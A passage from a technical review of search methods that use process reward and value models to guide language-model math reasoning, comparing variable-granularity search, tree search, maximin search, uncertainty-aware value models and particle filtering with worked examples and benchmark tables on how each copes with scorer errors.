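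The looser requirement brings back the problem in the theorem by Rashid and colleagues. Many sets of prefix scores have the same average, so training does not determine which set the scorer learns. A scorer could overrate one opening token and underrate the prefix that follows by the same amount without changing the average. The nonsense-word test and the better AlpacaEval results suggest that the network learned something useful, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

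Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where the policy needs help. If the policy is confident that 5 × 12 is 50, the entropy is low and selective guidance does not intervene. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later. When the policy is uncertain, selective guidance applies the same scores as full guidance, so a token that the scorer overrates gains just as much.

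## Search rules that rely less on the score

A search can use the scorer less often by turning guidance off wherever the policy is confident. Step-level searches can also score only some steps, stop guidance partway through, or prevent one family of similar prefixes from dominating the search. Other rules estimate how much to trust each score. None of these methods changes the policy, and most work with an existing scorer.

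### Scoring every few steps

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes variable-granularity search, in which a setting g controls how many steps the policy generates between selections.

1. The program scores all candidates and keeps the best B₁.
2. The policy extends each of these by g − 1 steps without any scoring.
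3. The policy writes B₂ alternative next steps for each extended prefix, and the program returns to step 1.

With g = 1, the method is ordinary beam search. When g is as large as the number of steps in a solution, the method scores only finished solutions, which makes it best-of-N.

Selecting less often gives an overrated step fewer chances to be selected, but it also lets more ordinary mistakes through. Which effect is larger depends on the policy. In the earlier trap example, 1% of proposed steps were wrong but outscored everything else. Suppose again that an answer takes 20 steps and the search keeps one of four candidate prefixes. A weak policy writes correct steps 90% of the time and plainly wrong ones 9% of the time. For a strong policy, the rates are 98.9% and 0.1%. The table gives the chance that all 20 steps are correct.

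| Steps between selections | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 23% | 60% |
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| No selection | 12% | 80% |

The weak policy needs the scorer to remove ordinary mistakes. The strong policy makes so few of them that selection mostly finds traps.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, reached its highest accuracy on MATH-500 at g = 3, about 4% above its best with g = 1. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, did best at g = 2 and got worse at g = 4. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best when the program selected after every step (g = 1).

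Chen and colleagues found that harder problems within MATH needed more frequent scoring, but on 90 AIME problems, all three policies tended to do better with less frequent scoring at medium and high budgets. They suggest that broader exploration helps more on AIME, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there. A less reliable PRM would be consistent with overoptimization, but accuracy figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

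A larger g also reduces computation, because the policy extends only the prefixes that survive selection. For each step of the solution, the policy generates an average of (g − 1 + B₂)/g steps per kept prefix. With B₂ = 4, that is 4 steps at g = 1, 2.5 at g = 2 and 1.75 at g = 4. Chen and colleagues found that using compute for a larger scorer helped more than using it to generate more alternatives at each selection.

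They then used 250 separate problems to choose the best g for each difficulty level and budget, and tested those choices on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter policy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Answers | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse verifier tree search | Chosen g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| 128 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| 256 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 90.4 |

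By their estimate, the search with a chosen g used between 51% and 59% of beam search's compute. It was also more accurate with the same number of answers, so selecting less often seems to have helped in itself. The estimate treats each PRM call as if the PRM read a single token, so it understates the compute every method uses for scoring.

The lead over diverse verifier tree search is less than one point, or at most five problems out of 500. The paper's headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from choosing g on the test problems. When g is chosen on the separate problems, the largest gain is 3.2 points. The method also uses MATH's difficulty labels, which a user with a new question would not have.

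*PRM-BAS* (2025) keeps scoring every step but selects more gently at the start. It reduces the number of kept prefixes b as the answer grows:

b at step t = max(b₀ − kt, ε),

where b₀ is the initial width, k sets how fast the beam narrows and ε is a minimum. With b₀ = 8, k = 2 and ε = 1, the width goes from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and then 1. The rule is meant to protect good prefixes while the PRM has little text to judge.

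In its usual setting, *PRM-BAS* samples one continuation for each prefix it keeps. The search then discards prefixes but never copies them, so its answer is always one of b₀ independent samples. It therefore cannot make any answer more than b₀ times as likely as under the policy, which is the same limit as for best-of-N with b₀ samples.

The paper cites the PRM's training loss, which was highest on early steps, as evidence that early scores are unreliable. Even a perfect value model would show this pattern, as with the weak early correlations in the tree search comparison. A wide early beam makes sense either way, because early scores carry less information. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* similarly attributes beam search's accuracy to its tolerance for steps that look poor at first but lead to higher-scoring ones.

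### Stopping when step quality peaks

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, studied PRM-guided beam search with models that write long chains of thought. Guided search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM. They attributed this to step quality, which on average either peaks and then declines or declines from the start. Continuing the search past the peak therefore adds worse steps.

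Their remedy halts the search when it detects the peak from *z-scores* of the PRM's rewards. A z-score measures how far a value lies from an average in standard deviations:

z = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

For example, if nearby rewards average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a reward of 0.70 has a z-score of −2.5. Because the rule uses local rewards, it responds to changes within a solution rather than to how high the PRM's scores tend to be overall. Across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes, early stopping outperformed both standard PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM.

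This rule guards against a decline that shows up in the score. Overoptimization would not produce such a decline, because the score keeps rising. The rule could still help indirectly by ending some searches before overoptimization begins. Comparing it with stopping at a fixed length would show how much of the benefit depends on the PRM's signal.

Guided search can also work on long chains of thought without early stopping. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to choose among blocks of text from DeepSeek models. They report that performance improves with more test-time compute. Their value model does not need the text divided into steps, which are hard to define in long chains. The declining returns in *Reasoning Is Not a Race* may therefore depend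 on the scorer and the unit of selection as well as on the length of the reasoning.

### Separate trees

Diverse verifier tree search divides a budget of N candidates into N/M trees. In each tree, the policy generates M candidates for the next step, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from it. With N = 16 and M = 4, four prefixes survive each round, as in a beam search that keeps four, but they always come from four different trees.

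Using separate trees guards against one overrated prefix filling the beam with its descendants. Suppose that, in the trap example with the weak policy, every continuation of a trap also outscores everything else. In a beam search that keeps 4 of 16 candidates, a single surviving trap fills the beam with its four continuations in the next round. After 20 steps, about 5% of these searches still contain a correct answer. Four separate trees produce a correct answer 91% of the time with the same number of generated steps.

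Most of that advantage disappears if the program returns the highest-scoring answer. It would return a trapped answer if even one tree produced one, so the result would be correct only 4% of the time. A vote can do better because correct answers match one another and trapped ones may not.

Raising the budget adds trees but leaves M candidates in each pool, so selection within a tree gets no stronger. Separate trees therefore also limit the number of chances to find an overrated step. However, the search cannot shift budget from other trees to one with a very good prefix.

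Song and colleagues compared the methods using five policies and three PRMs. The table shows the methods' MATH-500 accuracy, in percent, averaged over the policies and over budgets from 4 to 256.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse verifier tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 61.4 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 65.7 | 68.8 | 71.0 |

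Separate trees beat beam search in all 15 pairings of policy and PRM. With Math-Shepherd, however, beam search did worse than best-of-N, and separate trees closed only about a quarter of that gap. Each tree still relies on the PRM at every step, so separating the trees can't make up for a PRM that often scores the wrong continuation highest.

On AIME, separate trees beat beam search in nine pairings and lost in six. Five of the six losses were with policies of one billion parameters or fewer. A weak policy seldom finds a good step on such problems, so concentrating the budget on one when it appears probably helps. But accuracy in most of these pairings was below 5%, so the differences amount to very few problems.

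Chen and colleagues also found that separate trees generally worked better with a small policy and a large scorer, while beam search worked better with a large policy and a small scorer. *Stepwise Reasoning Checkpoint Analysis* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that both methods often produce solutions that are too similar. Separate trees keep one prefix from taking over the whole search, but the policy may still write nearly the same solution in each tree.

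### A penalty for keeping similar prefixes

Joo and Klabjan's maximin search allows all prefixes to compete but penalises a beam whose members resemble one another. Its starting assumption is that a scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes. The method measures the similarity of prefixes i and j by

K(i, j) = exp(−γ × (2 − 2 cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the PRM's internal representations of the two prefixes, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls as the angle grows. Identical representations give K = 1, and very different ones give a value closer to 0.

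The penalty follows from a geometric argument. For this K, we can assign each prefix i a unit vector uᵢ so that uᵢ · uⱼ equals the similarity of prefixes i and j. We assume that the scorer's error on prefix i is e · uᵢ, where e is an unknown vector of length at most B. Similar prefixes have nearly identical vectors and therefore nearly equal errors.

The total error over the kept prefixes is e · (u₁ + u₂ + …). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total error is at most B times the length of the summed vector. The squared length of that sum is the sum of all the pairwise dot products, including each vector with itself. This gives

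largest possible total error = B × √(Σᵢ Σⱼ K(i, j)).

Four prefixes with no similarity have a largest total error of 2B, while four identical ones have 4B, because all their errors can point the same way. Maximin search keeps the set with the largest

total score − B × √(Σᵢ Σⱼ K(i, j)).

This is the best total quality that the search can guarantee under the assumption. The name comes from maximising the minimum.

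In the baker's problem, the step-level search had to keep two of four continuations. Two left out the unsold rolls and scored 0.91 and 0.90, and two subtracted them and scored 0.88 and 0.87. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two continuations of the same kind and 0.3 between two of different kinds, and B = 0.2.

| Kept pair | Total score | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 and 0.90, both wrong | 1.81 | 0.39 | 1.42 |
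| 0.91 and 0.88, one of each | 1.79 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 0.88 and 0.87, both right | 1.75 | 0.39 | 1.36 |

Ordinary beam search keeps both wrong continuations. Maximin search keeps one of each kind, so the correct answer of 104 dollars remains within reach.

The penalty can overturn only a limited lead. Suppose a beam of w prefixes contains no viable one. Let α be the lowest similarity between its weakest member and the others, and β the highest similarity between those others and the best viable prefix outside the beam. Joo and Klabjan prove that replacing the weakest member with this viable prefix improves the objective whenever their scores differ by less than

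B × (α − β) × (w − 1)/w.

In the example this limit is 0.06, and the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is only 0.02. A prefix that the scorer overrates by more than the limit may still displace the viable one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the best set contains a viable prefix, since another set of wrong prefixes might score higher.

The similarity measure has to group prefixes by their mistakes. In the baker's problem, the two wrong continuations had different opening lines. If the PRM's representations grouped prefixes by opening line instead, their similarity would be 0.3 and they would receive the smaller penalty. Their result would rise to 1.49, and maximin search would keep both.

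### How maximin search performed

Finding the exact best set is impractical because there are about 490 trillion ways to keep 16 of 64 prefixes. The program builds several sets step by step, then improves each by swapping one member at a time. With 16 candidates, this added less than 0.3% to the running time.

The table compares maximin search with best-of-N and ordinary step-level search, using Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Each cell gives percent accuracy at budgets of 16 and 64 candidates.

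| Policy and benchmark | Best-of-N | Step-level search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3, 88.4 | 87.4, 87.5 | 88.9, 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2, 76.8 | 72.4, 76.6 | 76.8, 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7, 16.7 | 8.9, 15.6 | 16.7, 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 15.6, 17.8 | 13.3, 17.8 | 15.6, 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3, 89.6 | 88.9, 91.4 | 89.8, 91.2 |
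| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4, 65.8 | 63.2, 66.4 | 63.8, 70.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 6.7, 5.6 | 4.4, 7.8 | 8.9, 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 2.2, 3.3 | 2.2, 6.7 | 2.2, 7.8 |

Maximin search beat ordinary step-level search in 13 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost one. Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17–35%, but this is a relative gain dominated by the AIME results. Phi's accuracy on AIME 2024, for example, doubles from 4.4% to 8.9%, which means solving between one and two more of the 30 problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain is just under 2 percentage points.

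Ordinary step-level search improved in every row of the table when the budget rose from 16 to 64 candidates, so there was no decline for maximin search to correct. If the penalty helped mainly by preventing overoptimization, its advantage should grow with the budget, but on GSM8K and MATH-500 the average advantage was almost the same at both budgets. The results fit better with a general benefit from variety, which would help a search of any size.

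In the noise test described earlier, maximin search also lost less accuracy than ordinary step-level search (5.4% versus 16.9% at the highest noise level). The penalty is designed for errors that similar prefixes share, but the noise was independent for each prefix, so maximin search probably held up because it still chose varied prefixes after the scores had become nearly useless. The experiments did not include diverse verifier tree search, so they can't show whether the penalty works better than simply separating the trees.

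The value of B matters too. Calculating it properly requires knowing the true quality of some prefixes. When that is unknown, Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the PRM's scores vary between the steps of a solution. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this estimate gave 79% accuracy, compared with 76% for ordinary step-level search. Fixed values of B between 0.03 and 1 gave between 71% and 78%, and measuring similarity by ordinary distance instead of angle gave 74%.

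### Value models that output a distribution

Maximin search applies the same error limit B to every candidate in a round. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) instead estimate uncertainty for each prefix. They had earlier found that search with a value model loses coverage relative to repeated sampling, and they attribute this to unreliable values for text unlike the training data.

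Their value model computes

value = x · b + x(W + W₀)ζ.

Here x is the network's internal representation of the prefix, and x · b is an ordinary value estimate. W₀ is a fixed random matrix, W is a learned matrix, and ζ is a random vector with ten entries. Each new ζ gives a different value for the same prefix.

During training, the model has to predict the same correctness label for a prefix whichever of the ten components it uses, and it can do so only by learning a W that cancels W₀ on the training text. The random part is therefore small for prefixes like those in the training text, and the values are close together. The values spread out on unfamiliar prefixes because W cancels W₀ poorly there. The large network runs only once per prefix, so additional draws take little extra compute.

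*Group Thompson Sampling* uses these draws to choose which prefixes to keep. It draws one ζ, uses it to value every candidate, and keeps the one with the highest value. It repeats this with new draws until it has enough different prefixes. On each draw, a candidate's chance of selection is therefore its estimated probability of being the best.

Suppose two candidates have average values of 0.80 and 0.75. If both have a standard deviation of 0.02 and their draws are independent, the second has the higher draw about 4% of the time. If the second's standard deviation is 0.10 instead, it has the higher draw about 31% of the time. The rule reduces the chance of discarding a good prefix that the value model underrates because it is unfamiliar.

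Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. Their ordinary value model was the same trained network with the random part switched off. The search generated eight candidates per step for each finished answer. The table gives coverage in percent.

| Finished answers | 1 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Search with ordinary values | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
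| Search with Group Thompson Sampling | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

With 16 answers, the method closed almost all of the gap with repeated sampling but did not pull ahead, even though the search generated about eight times as many steps. With one answer, it did worse than ordinary search, because a random draw sometimes misses the best candidate and the search has no other prefix to fall back on. It helped more with larger candidate pools, where ordinary search got worse. With 256 candidates and 16 answers, it beat ordinary search by 5.5 points.

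Some of the benefit came from randomness itself. When Yu and colleagues kept the candidates most likely to be the best, without drawing at random, coverage was lower than with Group Thompson Sampling. The earlier finding that nearly random selection kept viable prefixes more often than selection by top score also suggests that randomness helps. A comparison with equally random draws that ignore uncertainty would show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

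The benefit may also be limited to problems the value model handles fairly well. Yu and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates are ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where they recommend improving the value model first.

### Rescoring doubtful prefixes

Song and colleagues' Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search uses an existing PRM and estimates uncertainty with *dropout*. As described earlier, this means rescoring a prefix with random parts of the PRM switched off.

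1. The PRM scores each candidate seven times, and the program calculates the average and the spread.
2. The program treats candidates with a large spread as doubtful. It compares each one's average, plus a bonus, with the best average among the other candidates.
3. The PRM scores the competitive doubtful candidates more times, which makes their averages more precise.
4. The program divides the next continuations among all candidates in proportion to exp(average/0.2).

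The rule is meant to correct unreliable scores before the search uses them. A second version uses a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, to adjust the thresholds and budgets during the search.

Song and colleagues support the approach with two propositions. Suppose each step has a probability ε of presenting an unfamiliar candidate, the PRM then picks the wrong candidate with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. After T steps, the expected loss is at least

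T × ε × ρ × Δ.

With ε = 10%, ρ = 30% and Δ = 10 percentage points, the loss over 20 steps is at least 6 percentage points. The loss grows in proportion to the answer's length.

The second proposition assumes that the PRM scores each candidate K times at step t and that the program adds a bonus of √(2 log t / K) to the average. The expected loss is then at most

2ε × Σ √(2 log t / K)

plus a constant, where the sum runs over the steps. If K grows in proportion to t, this limit grows only as fast as √(T log T), more slowly than the length of the answer.

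The proposition holds only if the average over passes equals the true value, so it does not cover the systematic overrating that causes the most damage in search. The bonus is the same for every candidate in a round, so it does not affect the ranking, and all the improvement comes from averaging more scores. With a constant seven passes per step, the limit would grow slightly faster than the answer's length, so the guarantee does not apply to the practical method.

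In the practical method, the program uses the bonus only to choose which candidates to score again. In the earlier example, a PRM gave a calculation error a score of 0.85 with high variance and a correct step 0.76 with low variance. If further scoring passes confirmed the 0.85 average, the wrong step would get 61% of the next continuations and the correct step 39%. The wrong step's high variance would not reduce its share. The correct step would stay in the search because the program divides continuations among candidates instead of keeping only the one with the highest score.

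Across the 15 pairings of policy and PRM, the basic version averaged 70.6% on MATH-500 and the version with a trained controller averaged 72.4%. The strongest of the other methods, DORA, which spreads its budget over different lines of reasoning, scored 68.8%. Song and colleagues give 73.7% for the controller version in their text, but their detailed results average to 72.4%. They matched the budgets by running time, counting 18 scoring passes as equal to writing one step.

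Removing the uncertainty estimate from the basic version lowered accuracy on MATH-500 in all three pairings that they tested.

| Policy and PRM | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 85.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7 | 64.5 |

The version without uncertainty scores each prefix only once, so it also loses the benefit of averaging. A fairer test would give every candidate the same number of passes and use only the averages. Accuracy rose as the initial number of passes grew from two to about seven, then levelled off. Averaging alone could explain this pattern.

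### Errors that uncertainty estimates miss

Dropout and random components both measure how much different versions of one scorer disagree. For any prefix, the average squared error of those versions is

(average score − true value)² + variance of the scores.

The program can estimate the variance, but not the first term, which requires knowing the true value. If all versions overrate a prefix by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prefix appears completely reliable.

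Faulty labels produce this kind of error. If hard rollout labels mark steps such as "5 × 12 = 50 rolls" as correct, every version of the scorer will learn to do the same. More training data of the same kind would make the versions agree more without making them more accurate.

The scale of the scores can also hide disagreement. Many PRMs compute an unbounded number and convert it to a probability p with the logistic function. A small change in that number changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, which is a factor of 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. The same disagreement in the unbounded number therefore looks about 25 times smaller at a score of 0.99 than at 0.5. Searching for high scores leads to prefixes with scores near 1, where the disagreement estimate is least likely to reveal a problem.

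Maximin search has a similar weakness when it estimates B from the variation between step scores. In Liu and colleagues' right-triangle example, every step of the faulty solution scored at least 0.90. Scores that vary this little give a small estimate of B, so the penalty is weakest when the PRM is consistently wrong.

Even a reliable uncertainty estimate doesn't determine whether the search should favour prefixes with uncertain scores or avoid them. Group Thompson Sampling gives these prefixes extra chances, which helps if the scorer underrates unfamiliar but correct reasoning. If the scorer overrates unfamiliar mistakes, the rule keeps more of them. Hallak and colleagues' correction for Atari games instead subtracts a penalty from less reliable values.

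Favouring uncertain options makes sense when trying one reveals how good it is, as when a gambler tries a new slot machine. A language model search gets no such feedback, because continuing a doubtful prefix only produces more text, which the same scorer evaluates. When Yu and colleagues ranked candidates by their average value plus one standard deviation, coverage fell below that of the ordinary value model, which ignores uncertainty.

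Comparing scorers trained on different labels would reveal some errors that dropout cannot. It would still miss errors the scorers share, which may be common, as they were among Iyengar's language-model judges.

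## Random resampling and backtracking instead of keeping the top score

Some methods give up the aim of finding the highest-scoring answer. They try to draw an answer at random from a *target distribution*, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

P(y) × r(y),

the policy's probability of the answer times its reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target contains only correct answers, in the proportions in which the policy writes them. The ideal rule for token-level guidance has the same form, with exp(w × r) in place of r.

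Resampling at random instead of keeping the top score matters when the scorer overrates rare answers. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.9, 69% are wrong and score 0.2, and 1% are wrong but score 1.0.

| Method | Returns a correct answer | Returns an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 73% | 4% |
| Best-of-100 | 37% | 63% |
| Best-of-500 | 1% | 99% |
| Exact draw from the target | 65% | 2% |

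Best-of-4 does better than the exact draw, which returns a low-scoring wrong answer a third of the time. The advantage of random drawing is that more computation only brings the result closer to the same 65%, whereas best-of-N selects more strongly for high scores as N grows. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that scoring errors distort the top of a distribution more than its bulk.

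Random drawing depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Squaring every score in the example would raise the exact draw's accuracy from 65% to 87% without changing what best-of-N returns, since best-of-N uses only the order. A developer therefore has to choose how sharply the target favours high scores, much as they would choose a guidance weight.

### Beam search can fail with exact values

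Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search fails even though the value model makes no errors. The policy writes a string of digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a string of 20 digits, the rewards are:

- 1 if the first digit is 0 and the last ten are all 0
- 1/512 if the first digit is 1
- 0 otherwise

After an opening 0, the policy ends with ten zeros one time in 1,024, so the exact value is 1/1,024. After an opening 1, the exact value is 1/512. Digits two to ten don't affect the value, so at the tenth digit all 512 prefixes that start with 1 outscore every prefix that starts with 0. A beam search with a width of up to 512 therefore keeps only prefixes that start with 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512.

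Drawing from the target keeps an opening 0 one time in three. With exact values, every digit from the eleventh on is then 0, because a single 1 would reduce the value to zero. The average reward is just over 1/3, so ten draws have a 98% chance of including an answer with the full reward.

Beam search fails because the value, estimated from rollouts, is the average reward the policy would get without guidance, but the search will keep guiding the policy. If the scorer estimated the best reachable reward instead, even a search of width 1 would find the right answer.

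The example depends on graded rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards and exact values, a search that considers every possible next token cannot fail in this way. A prefix's value is the average of its continuations' values, so at least one continuation has a value at least as high as the prefix's. The best value therefore never falls and must end at 1. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search earns more reward than sampling on some other problems.

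### Four prefixes through two rounds

*Sequential Monte Carlo*, or particle filtering, approximates a draw from the target with a population of prefixes, called particles.

1. The policy extends every prefix by one step.
2. The program gives each extended prefix a weight, which is its new score divided by its score before the extension.
3. The program draws a new population of the same size, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.
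4. It repeats these steps until the answers are complete, then draws one of them by weight.

Suppose the policy writes four openings to the baker's problem, and a value model scores them. The openings all extend the same question, so the weights in this round are proportional to the scores.

| Opening | Score | Chance per draw | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 rolls | 0.60 | 38% | 2 |
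| We need the money from the rolls that were sold | 0.50 | 31% | 1 |
| One tray brings in 24 dollars | 0.40 | 25% | 1 |
| 5 + 12 = 17 rolls | 0.10 | 6% | 0 |

The policy then adds one line to each of the four prefixes in the new population.

| Prefix | New line | Old score | New score | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 rolls, first copy | 60 − 8 = 52 rolls sold | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 39% |
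| 60 rolls, second copy | 60 × 2 = 120 dollars | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 11% |
| Money from the rolls sold | 5 × 12 = 60 rolls | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 34% |
| One tray, 24 dollars | 5 × 24 = 120 dollars | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 16% |

The division stops the program from counting the same score twice. When the weights along a path are multiplied, each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the final score divided by the starting score. An overrated step therefore has only a temporary advantage. If the line about 17 rolls had scored 0.90 and its continuations 0.05, it would have received extra copies in the first round, but each copy would have had a weight of only 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06, in the second.

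This correction works only if better prefixes survive the first round. In the example, the overrated opening would take all four places 2% of the time. A beam search of width 1 would always keep only that opening.

### Particle filtering with a PRM

Puri and colleagues applied particle filtering to mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math PRM. Their target distribution favours answers in which the PRM accepts every step. In their published algorithm, a prefix's chance of selection is proportional to exp(score), without dividing by the previous score. A prefix that stays overrated for several rounds is therefore more likely to be selected in each of them.

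The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, with a budget of 64 answers.

| Policy | Single answer | Weighted best-of-N | Diverse verifier tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering solved one or two more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than diverse verifier tree search did with every policy tested. It also needed fewer answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, tree search had to generate 128 answers to match particle filtering's result with 8.

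Puri and colleagues left out ordinary beam search because separate trees had done better in an earlier test at budgets above 16, and because the available beam search program was slower. Their main results use only the best of the PRMs they tried, so they show that resampling makes good use of a good scorer but not whether it tolerates a bad one. A smaller test on 100 MATH-500 questions addresses tolerance more directly. In that test, a weaker scorer, EurusPRM-Stage2, did relatively poorly with few particles but caught up with the Qwen PRM at larger budgets, which is the opposite of the trend overoptimization would have produced.

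### Populations that collapse too early

Drawing with replacement loses variety even when all the scores are equal. In four draws from four equally weighted prefixes, each prefix has a 32% chance of never being drawn. Unequal weights speed up the loss, and once all the remaining candidates descend from one prefix, resampling can no longer remove an early mistake in that prefix.

The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*,

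1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²),

where the weights sum to 1. Four equal weights give 4. If one prefix has 85% of the weight and the others have 5% each, the effective size is 1.4.

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, blame premature exploitation on overconfident early scores. On 128 MATH-500 problems, the Qwen PRM's scores for partial solutions of 1,000 tokens were consistently higher than the share of continuations that succeeded. Raising every weight by the same factor would do no harm, but the weights also varied a great deal early on, when there was little evidence for preferring one prefix over another.

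Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the weights when the effective size falls to half the population or less. It divides the scores by a temperature of

(N / effective size) × (1 − t/T)

at step t of T. In the example with one dominant prefix, the temperature a fifth of the way through would be 2.3, which cuts that prefix's share from 85% to 53%. The program applies this rule only in the first half of the search. It also uses *systematic resampling*, which takes evenly spaced draws from a single random starting point, so that four equally weighted prefixes always get one copy each.

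If the scores lay between 0 and 1 and the program used exp(score) as the weight, no prefix could have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, and the effective size could never fall below 79% of the population. The collapse that Giannone and colleagues observed therefore implies larger differences, such as those between unbounded scores that have not yet been converted to probabilities.

The next table gives AIME accuracy in percent, averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles and five runs.

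| Policy and year | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering | Entropic particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 25.1 |

These results include the comparison with beam search that Puri and colleagues omitted. Ordinary particle filtering beat beam search in three of the four comparisons, though its lead in the first row is less than one problem in 30. On 128 MATH-500 problems with the smaller policy, ordinary particle filtering scored 60.2%, compared with 62.5% for beam search and 66.4% for the entropic version.

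Giannone and colleagues say their method helps most with few particles, but in all four rows its gain over ordinary particle filtering is larger when they weight the average toward large budgets. They add a lookahead version that multiplies each prefix's weight by the PRM's score for one sampled next step, then discards that step. With Qwen3-1.7B, it raised average accuracy from 25.0% to 25.6% on AIME 2024 and from 20.8% to 23.0% on AIME 2025. They acknowledge that neither technique can correct a PRM that is consistently wrong.

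The same problem arises without a learned scorer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) weights prefixes by the policy's uncertainty and warns that one brief drop in entropy could make the whole population collapse onto a flawed path. It adjusts the weights to prevent this.

### A walk that can erase its last step

Sequential Monte Carlo cannot return to a prefix once every copy is gone. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, keeps a single prefix but can always go back. It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling the solutions of constraint problems. At each move, the program stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses among the neighbouring prefixes with these weights:

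- erase the last step: score(prefix)
- add step v: P(v | prefix) × score(prefix + v)

Suppose the walk is at "5 × 12 = 60 rolls", which scores 0.60, and the policy has two equally likely next lines. Subtracting the unsold rolls scores 0.90, and multiplying by 2 dollars scores 0.25. The weights are 0.60 for going back, 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 for the subtraction and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the multiplication. When the program moves, it goes back 51% of the time, subtracts 38% of the time and multiplies 11% of the time.

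Suppose the walk has entered "5 + 12 = 17 rolls" because the scorer gave it 0.90, and every continuation scores 0.05. The weight for going back is 0.90 and the weights for going on add up to 0.05, so 95% of moves from this step go back, and the program can use the later scores to correct the earlier mistake.

Intermediate errors cancel exactly in the long run. Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the policy's probability of that prefix leaves the program's choices unchanged. The link between any prefix x and the one before it then has the same weight in both directions:

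P(x) × score(x).

A walk with this property spends time at each place in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer y has only one link, with weight P(y) × r(y) if the final score is the exact reward. The walk therefore visits finished answers in proportion to their target probabilities, and intermediate scores don't affect these proportions. Overrating a prefix makes the walk enter it more often but also backtrack from it more often.

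### What the guarantee requires

The cancellation holds in the long run, so the practical question is how long the walk takes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit under two assumptions. The final reward must be exact, and every intermediate score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For an answer of H steps, the number of moves needed to come within distance δ of the target is then about

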